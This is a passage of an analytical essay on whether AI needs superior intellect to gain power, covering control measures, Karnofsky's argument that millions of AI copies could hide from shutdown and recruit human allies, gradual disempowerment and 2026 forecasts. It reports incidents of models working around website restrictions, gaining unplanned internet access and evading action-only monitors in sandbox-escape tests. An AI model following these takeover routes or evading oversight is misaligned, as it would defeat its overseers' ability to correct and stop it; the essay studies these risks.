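Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They describe disaster as happening in two steps, in which a capable AI first acquires a lot of power and people then lose control of it. People who worry about superintelligence generally think the first step is very hard to prevent, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. Operators can give each system access only to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. According to a summary of a podcast by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor added that even capable systems cannot wield power in the real world without human and institutional choices.

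They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. Their own chess example counts against this claim. They write that a human playing alongside a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair is then as strong as the program, but the human contributes only permission to make each move. If all work became like this, people could still refuse permission, but they would find it hard to know when they should.

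They also concede that if a person had to approve every action an AI took, the person would either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They think that looser forms of oversight can avoid this, and that firms will adopt them because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. This is plausible for driverless cars, where a crash soon damages the company responsible, but less so where the harm appears slowly or falls on other people. They acknowledge that competition has not made social media safe. Their analysis also excludes military AI, which is a large omission for anyone asking whether AI could subordinate humanity, since governments have strong reasons to connect their most capable systems to weapons.

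Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, expresses a similar view as a formula. An agent's effect on the world is *IKC* + *KC* + *C*, where *I* is its intelligence, *K* its relevant knowledge and *C* its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. The three terms represent, in order, what the agent can achieve by discovering new things, following known procedures and using its authority alone.

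For example, a theorem-proving AI on a sealed computer might have *I* = 1, *K* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.01, which gives a total of about 0.03. A government minister of modest intellect might have *I* = 0.3, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.6, for a total of 0.99. In this formula, an agent needs control to have any effect, but it can have a large effect without intelligence. Luuk chose the formula to express these assumptions, so it makes the view clear but is not evidence for it.

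Luuk's argument about speed is more informative. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, a fraction *r* of which are useful. Its intelligence is the probability β that it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)*r*.

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19 percent of the time, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds 91 percent of the time. The superintelligent agent therefore makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

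In simulations, Luuk compared digital work, where tests were quick, with physical work, where each test took a hundred times as long. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish the physical work, compared with 9.4 for the digital work. Requiring permission for certain steps also reduced the benefit of intelligence. In digital work, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas and so spent most of its time waiting for approval.

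The upper limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. Nobody can be right more than 100 percent of the time, so an agent that is right a tenth of the time can't improve by more than a factor of ten. The model also assumes that intelligence never makes a test quicker, although good scientists often find quicker tests, and Amodei expects AI to do so too. But Luuk is right that slow experiments and required permissions would delay even a perfect reasoner.

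Luuk acknowledges that this protection is weaker in purely digital domains. Hacking is the most important of these, because a hacker turns knowledge directly into control. The Mythos model's reported break-ins to classified US systems are probably the best evidence so far that intellectual ability can bring some kinds of power. They are also a reminder that operators cannot rely on permissions the AI can change.

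### Copying, persuasion and strategy

Comparing AI with clever but powerless people also leaves out the fact that an AI can be copied and a person can't. Its developers can make a thousand copies with the same memories and put one in every government department, and an AI that had escaped their control might do this too. The right comparison may therefore be with a whole country of people like Trevithick. The copies would still have to work together, though, and shared training doesn't guarantee that they will. At the simulated mathematics conference, for instance, the AI agents argued over whether to exploit the faulty proof checker.

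Another reply is that an AI could also have the abilities people use to gain power. Today's models excel at mathematics and coding partly because developers train them on those tasks. Developers could also train a model to negotiate, build alliances and judge character. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes solving technical problems from strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources and adapt when a plan fails. Overthrowing a government, unlike proving a theorem, involves opponents who respond to the attempt. An AI that excels at mathematics is therefore not necessarily a good strategist, but nothing prevents it from being one.

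Games offer some evidence that AI can learn these skills. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of human players at an online version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by making and breaking alliances. But every Diplomacy player begins with recognised authority over a country, whereas an AI outside the game would first have to get people to grant it authority.

The best evidence on social skill is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its first study, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by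 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. After allowing for chance, the researchers found that none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

To find out why, the researchers let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had originally written about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. So the AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster, not by making better use of each sentence. This suggests that an AI can gain influence over people without reasoning better than the best of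 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments come close to testing this. In the last one, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But people often give to charity willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected on these grounds to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. Their prediction therefore has not been refuted, though their more general view that humans are already close to the limits of persuasion looks doubtful. A better test would be whether an AI could talk trained guards into giving up a password that the guards knew they would lose money by revealing.

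Persuading a stranger in a 14-minute conversation is also much easier than winning an organisation's trust over several years. An AI that won such trust would have something much closer to the authority that makes presidents powerful.

### Whether a lead would last

An AI with a large lead would still have to keep it long enough to win. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. A country that feared for its missiles could move them, hide them or build more. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, and that rivals could steal the leading model. It also argues that countries afraid of falling behind might sabotage the model or even attack the data centres.

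These are good reasons to doubt that one country could use AI to dominate all the others, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could dominate humanity. If China stole an American model, the two countries would be evenly matched, but both would then depend on the same model. If that model had dangerous aims, it could pursue them in both countries.

An AI might also gain power by working for people who already have it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an AI-driven takeover is surely easier when the AI systems are helping willing humans who already have a lot of power. A general who needs better plans could gain more from such an AI than someone without an army could. Intellect then brings power by increasing what somebody already has, and the AI itself may not end up with any.

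### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Bostrom did not think that controlling the world always takes superhuman intellect. *Superintelligence 8* describes his idea of a "wise singleton", an actor that is patient, internally coordinated, careful to avoid catastrophes, and unopposed. He thought such an actor could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. The lack of opponents matters, because humanity would presumably oppose an AI that tried to take control.

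Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could win even against opponents without being more intelligent than they are. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky 2022), he supposes that somebody develops an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can do from a computer. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the developer would be able to run a great many copies. Karnofsky's calculation uses estimates adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra:

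1. Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing power needed for training would therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years.
4. Divided differently, it would run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks there might soon be billions of copies, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

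The figures are very uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be about 30 million copies. If training also took a tenth as much, there would be about 3 million, which is similar to the "millions of copies" in Amodei's definition. Three million human-level workers who never sleep would make a very large research organisation or intelligence agency, though they could not outnumber humanity.

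Karnofsky expects that the AI systems would prepare for people trying to switch off the computers. They would recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or appear to do their normal work while using a company's computers for their own purposes. From a safe base, they could make money, develop weapons and look for ways to take over other people's machines. He doesn't think it would help much if different companies and governments had their own AI, because the outcome depends on the total resources of the AI systems compared with those of humans.

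A serious objection to this comparison is that it assumes the AI systems are all on the same side. Karnofsky assumes this deliberately, to ask whether they could win before asking whether they would try. But much of a group's power comes from unity. Three hundred million citizens could overthrow almost any government if they all acted together without warning. Governments survive partly because citizens disagree, don't know whom to trust and sometimes report one another to the police. AI systems working for different companies, under different instructions and with other AI systems watching them, might have similar trouble acting together.

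Copies of one model probably have an advantage over citizens here, since they are likely to share any flaw in their aims. So the objection doesn't defeat Karnofsky's argument, but it makes the argument depend on how well copies can cooperate in secret. If they can't, having 300 million of them might be safer than having fewer, because more of them could report a plot.

The argument also doesn't settle whether power requires intellectual superiority. It shows that an AI wouldn't have to outthink the best individuals, since no single copy is superhuman. But hundreds of millions of skilled workers cooperating at high speed could probably outperform any group of ten thousand experts at work that can be divided up. So they might come close to meeting the group-based definition, and would be a good example of what Bostrom called collective superintelligence.

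### Smith's three conditions

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith thinks that AI became superintelligent when developers combined roughly human-level language and reasoning with the speed and memory that computers already had. A model can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and work without rest. Smith suspects that AI may never be much better than the most thoughtful humans at judgement or intuition. He doesn't think it would need to be, since humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory.

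In March 2026 he bet that the AI of the time could defeat humans and take control of Earth if it had three things:

- permanent autonomy and long-term memory
- highly capable robots
- an automated supply chain for producing more AI, with no human workers at any stage.

He admits that he might be wrong, but doubts that he would still be wrong three or four years later.

The conditions of this bet supply most of the power. An AI with capable robots and factories that need no human workers already has much of what an army and an economy provide. Similarly, an ordinary chess player might beat a grandmaster who started without a queen, but mostly because of the missing queen. Smith's claim may well be true, but it leaves open how an AI would get the robots and factories. It might need a great deal of intellect to take them from people, but less if people simply gave them to it.

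People have reasons to create the conditions Smith lists. A company that sells AI assistants wants them to remember their work and run without supervision, a manufacturer wants better robots, and a chip maker wants fewer expensive workers. They could create these conditions without intending to put an AI in charge. The conditions are therefore worth watching, and Smith suggests restricting at least one of them. For example, an AI that depended on human technicians to replace broken chips could not safely get rid of the technicians.

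### Losing influence through ordinary competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take it. They argue that economies and governments now serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, mainly because somebody needs their work.

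If AI does the work instead, people lose much of this influence. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose to companies that don't, because AI is faster and easier to copy. Workers have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon replace, so employers have more reason to use AI. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Those companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use politics to protect their place in the economy.

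Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people remain rich but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions, while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford to live.

This story requires AI to be cheap and good enough at a very wide range of work, but not to surpass the best humans. A company may replace a translator with an AI that is slightly worse but costs a thousandth as much. Breadth matters because people who remained essential for even a few important jobs could still bargain by threatening to stop doing them. An AI that could prove every theorem but do nothing else would therefore hardly disempower anyone in this way, while one as competent as an average professional at everything might.

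Definitions that classify individual machines by their power have a problem, because people could lose control without anyone building an AI capable of taking over. Humanity could lose its influence to thousands of companies and government departments, each using AI systems that could not win a conflict with anyone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts underestimate resistance, because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse but not feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, vote for new laws or turn to violence well before AI has replaced them. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that major social conflict is more likely than a quiet loss of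 human influence, and that the process could stop, reverse or go differently in different countries.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to weaken opposition. This is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail. Jedlička is right that their account needs a better explanation of why resistance would fail.

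The timing of resistance may matter most. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so people have the most leverage while AI can do only part of their work. If they resist then, they have a good chance of keeping control, but they will have little left to withhold once AI can run power stations, courts and armies without them. Competition between countries makes early resistance harder, because a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Gradual disempowerment is therefore plausible but not inevitable.

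### Which claim has better support

The evidence that power doesn't require superior intellect is stronger than the evidence that superior intellect brings power, partly because one example is enough to show the first. People of ordinary intelligence have ruled countries throughout history. An AI might likewise gain power by being numerous, fast, cheap and useful enough for people to rely on. The persuasion experiments are a small example, since the AI beat experts mainly through speed and volume.

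The claim that intellect brings power requires that an AI could turn its intellect into power from most of its likely starting positions, against people who are trying to stop it. This seems false for an AI that excels in only a few fields, such as mathematics. A sealed computer that proves theorems has no power unless somebody can use its proofs to break into something. The claim is much more plausible for an AI that outdoes humans in nearly every field, including strategy, persuasion and hacking, especially if it has an internet connection. Bostrom's argument works best for this kind of AI, but much of the power that people usually credit to intelligence would then come from social and strategic skills.

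Researchers could test whether intellect brings power by putting increasingly capable models in a test environment with fixed permissions and defences. If better reasoning regularly allowed models to gain access that nobody had given them, restrictions on access would offer less protection than Narayanan, Kapoor and Luuk suppose. The case that intellect brings power would also be stronger if models trained only on mathematics and coding became much better at negotiation and long-term strategy, since this would suggest that the abilities behind power come with intellect and don't need separate training.

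Two results would weaken the case that AI can gain power without superior intellect. Large groups of human-level AI systems might repeatedly fail to cooperate on long projects unless people managed them. Labour might also keep roughly its present share of income even after AI had taken over most routine mental work, which would suggest that people remain hard to replace. If both happened, an AI would probably need to be far better than humans at something before it could threaten their position, and the two definitions would differ less than they now appear to.

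## Whether either threshold has been reached, and what forecasts say

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that maintain the Lean language and its main library of mathematics certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", in a post that Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reproduces. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied within hours that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, whereas developers have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself in all conditions. He added, NDTV (2026) reports, that no robot comes close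 to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

Musk's test was a single achievement in the hardest field, which is enough for the peak version of the field-based definition. El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't name the model he meant or offer any other evidence. LeCun was testing for breadth, and his examples also concern how much experience a machine needs and whether it can act in the physical world. Both could be right, and neither addressed whether AI could overpower anyone.

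LeCun had used his test before. When Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than humans, LeCun replied that a machine that smart could learn to drive in under a day, as Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reported. He also listed reasoning among the things AI lacked, a claim that is much harder to maintain after the Riemann proof.

### Driverless cars

LeCun was referring to "level 5" driving, the car industry's term for a car that can go anywhere, in any conditions, without human help. No such car exists, but some cars do drive without human help in certain places, and Waymo's give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable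 human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, and it compares the cars with ordinary drivers, whereas the field-based definition would require a comparison with the best drivers.

That same month, California barred driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A nervous beginner would almost certainly have stopped. So driverless cars are safer than most human drivers on the streets where they normally operate, but worse than a beginner in some unusual situations.

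A reader quoted by NDTV objected to LeCun's point about practice, saying that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training. That explains only part of the gap. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would have had about 100,000 hours of experience by that age, and a billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much. But the definitions of superintelligence by Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues concern how well a machine performs, and don't require it to learn from as little data as a child does. Needing more data also matters less to a company that can train one system and copy what it has learned to every car.

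Driving isn't among the highest intellectual fields, and a physicist who never learned to drive is no worse at physics. LeCun's examples are good evidence that AI isn't yet general, but they don't count against Musk's claim if he meant only that AI had surpassed the best mathematicians.

### Mathematics and physics

Mathematicians who know Lean have been able to check the Riemann proof themselves. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran it on his own computer and had seen at least three more successful checks by other professionals. The argument also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions that mathematicians use to study primes.

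The proof surprised even Anthropic, which had said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter proof isn't yet an explanation, but people have a much better chance of studying it.

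AI's share of the credit is less certain, since Alpöge guided Claude until the final stretch. No human guided OpenAI's model in this way on the Navier–Stokes problem, and ETV Bharat reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. But Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI used the same approach he and Alpöge had been following with AI tools. Critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company denies this.

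Even with these reservations, AI has surpassed humans at solving famous mathematical problems. People solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in the quarter-century before 2026, and AI then played a leading part in solving two more within three months. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize because, its president Martin Bridson explained, it drew up the rules "in a pre-AI era". His hesitation is about who should get the money rather than what AI can do.

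In *TheoPhysEval*, published in October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Some of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

A typical problem in this test would take a world expert about a day or less. A perfect score would therefore show that the model can do what the best physicists can do, far faster and more cheaply, but wouldn't show that it can solve problems beyond them. Someone had also already decided what to calculate and made sure that there was an answer, which is often the harder part of research.

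### Where AI still falls short

AI does much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI-safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree 77 percent of the time, and random guessing would give 50 percent. With so few pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five points, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

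Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. On this test too, a model could lose marks for being wiser than the experts, but a model with excellent judgement probably wouldn't disagree with them as often as random guesses would.

AI's forecasting ability is also uneven. Specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters at questions such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Conditional questions are about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier, and the experts interviewed for the article thought it was still worse at them than top human forecasters.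 Conditional questions matter more to a government because they concern the effects of its decisions.

Another weakness is learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks people who conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work misunderstand what automating a job involves. A new accountant becomes useful partly by finding out which clients pay late and which colleague knows the tax rules, and nobody writes such things down in a form that a model could use.

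AI is thus still jagged. It fairly consistently does best when someone else has posed the question and the answer can be checked reliably. Noah Smith, who thinks AI is already superintelligent, argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that human intelligence is jagged too. He notes that his rabbit distinguishes sounds better than he does, and nobody concludes that humans aren't intelligent. This is a good reason not to demand superiority at every task. But choosing research projects and learning a job are much closer to what people mean by intelligence than hearing is, so an AI that can't do them well has a more serious gap.

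AI therefore meets the peak version of the field-based definition in mathematics, at least for solving problems, but not the breadth version. It doesn't meet the group-based definition either, which requires an AI to outperform coordinated teams of people at virtually all tasks. The Riemann proof is striking by that standard, since one mathematician and an AI succeeded where generations of mathematicians had failed, but those generations never worked as one coordinated team.

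### What AI controls and what it can keep going by itself

Most of the evidence about power comes from developers and government testers. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People can therefore still stop these models, though OpenAI improved its ability to do so only after the incident.

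Anthropic reported a related problem in October. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Getting past a restriction on a website is a long way from subordinating a government, and Anthropic could still cut off Claude's access. But the company could respond only after discovering the behaviour, and in one case a false tip to the police went undetected for two months.

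Oversight may also be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are sealed test environments. It reported in December 2026 that recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. This suggests that an AI's operators will have less warning than they used to. It isn't evidence that any model could escape from a real data centre or would want to, because the sandboxes were weak and the models were following instructions.

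Dominating humanity would also require AI to keep itself going without people's help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with that horizon would complete a task ten times as long about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024. This calculation understates the success rate of an AI that can recover from its mistakes or run spare copies. It will also probably be out of date soon, because horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year.

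In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its agents, working unaided on research tasks, succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An AI that wanted to survive without its developers would need both skills, because it would have to keep its own copies running.

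It would also need electricity, replacement chips and people or robots to install them. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027 but thinks a shortage of robots will delay the automation of physical jobs, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. The same shortage limits what an AI could do after a takeover. Smith's conditions for defeating humanity include an automated supply chain, which present AI lacks.

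So AI doesn't appear to meet the power-based definition. This is less certain than the verdict on mathematics, because the evidence is about components of power, and nobody can run the contest that would settle the question. Experts also disagree far more about the next year than about AI's ability to prove theorems.

### Two survey dates 69 years apart

Forecasts of superintelligence can differ because people expect different things to happen or because they are forecasting different milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows how much the choice of milestone can affect a forecast. It reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

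Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. Both groups were to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

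In the survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years after the date for every task. These answers are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

The questions probably made people think of different things. "Every task" may suggest a list of separate exercises, like translating a page or writing a program. "Every occupation" suggests surgeons and head teachers, whose work is harder to separate into exercises. Before asking about every occupation, the questionnaire also asked about particular ones, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date became 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The difference in wording therefore affected the forecasts more than the year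 between the surveys did, even though GPT-4 was released that year.

Forecast dates also depend on whether they are for AI being able to do a job or actually doing it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He also gives a 50 percent chance that the "diffusion gap", the time between that point and AI actually doing half of those jobs, will be shorter than ten years. One can't simply add the two medians, but his forecast for when AI will do most office work could easily fall in the 2040s, although he expects AI to be capable of it much sooner.

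### The forecasts of November 2026

The most influential recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher exists when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

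*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a level above top-expert-dominating AI, defining it as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Artificial superintelligence meets the breadth version of the field-based definition even if a large margin over humans is required, while top-expert-dominating AI meets it only if no such margin is required. The definitions of these two levels don't mention power.

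Lifland and colleagues all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. These dates are much earlier than they previously forecast. Kokotajlo, who had expected the superhuman researcher sooner than his colleagues did, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

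Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that it was improving its AI about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches the result if the causes multiply each other, since AI's share would then be 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

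They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much more productive people report being with AI gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
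- Keeping only those runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research but adding that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled why the model was wrong, so the repaired version's dates aren't reliable to within a few months.

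In the median run of their full model, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The models in *TASTE*, which chose between safety proposals little better than chance, seem to be well below that level. Both findings could be correct, since a company can quickly find out whether an experiment made its model better, but not whether a safety proposal was wise. If so, AI could take over capabilities research while remaining poor at safety research.

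The project's dates had recently moved in the other direction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that an earlier update put superintelligence at 2034 and AI that codes autonomously in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new headline date of 2027 is for the superhuman AI researcher, a lower milestone than superintelligence, so part of the seven-year difference from 2034 comes from the change of milestone.

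Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree much less than their dates suggest, because the dates are for different milestones. Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. When both were asked whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that a serious plan is needed either way.

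They still disagree about whether AI can keep improving on a fixed supply of computing power and data. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as slow learning will quickly disappear. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence. "Full automation" is also a very demanding milestone. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said that by automating remote work he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely, and a few hard-to-automate tasks could delay that for years.

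Patel's forecast has moved closer to Kokotajlo's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, a slightly lower standard than that of Lifland and colleagues, who require AI to be better than the experts. He argues, much as Alexandr Wang does from the Riemann proof, that success at problems with checkable answers should carry over to AI research. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's November 2026 article *'I was seriously wrong'*.

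### The point of no return

In a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo proposed a milestone that, unlike these, marks when people lose control. He called it the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. His reason was that someone deciding whether to spend ten years on a research project needs to know how long the results could still make a difference, and that time may run out before machines visibly take charge.

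In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi gives a more general version, under which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He lists it separately from the development of a capable system, a visible takeover and human extinction, because people who discuss "timelines" may mean any of these.

The point of no return can come before an AI is able to seize control. Suppose an AI will be able to seize control at time *T* unless people stop it, and stopping it takes a period *L* of negotiation, new laws and enforcement. People then have to begin by *T* − *L*. If the AI could seize control in January 2029 and a treaty takes two years, they have to begin by January 2027. Throughout those two years people would still be running everything, and the AI might be worse than the best humans at many kinds of work.

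Some of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return involve AI that is not especially intelligent. In one example, a superhuman AI is still securely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build and release their own versions. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians can no longer restrict them. In a third, AI is unimpressive except at persuasion, and competing factions have used it so effectively that nobody can get a government to pay attention to the danger. The AI in the last two cases might fall far short of the field-based definition. This kind of point of no return can also come before any AI is able to defeat humanity.

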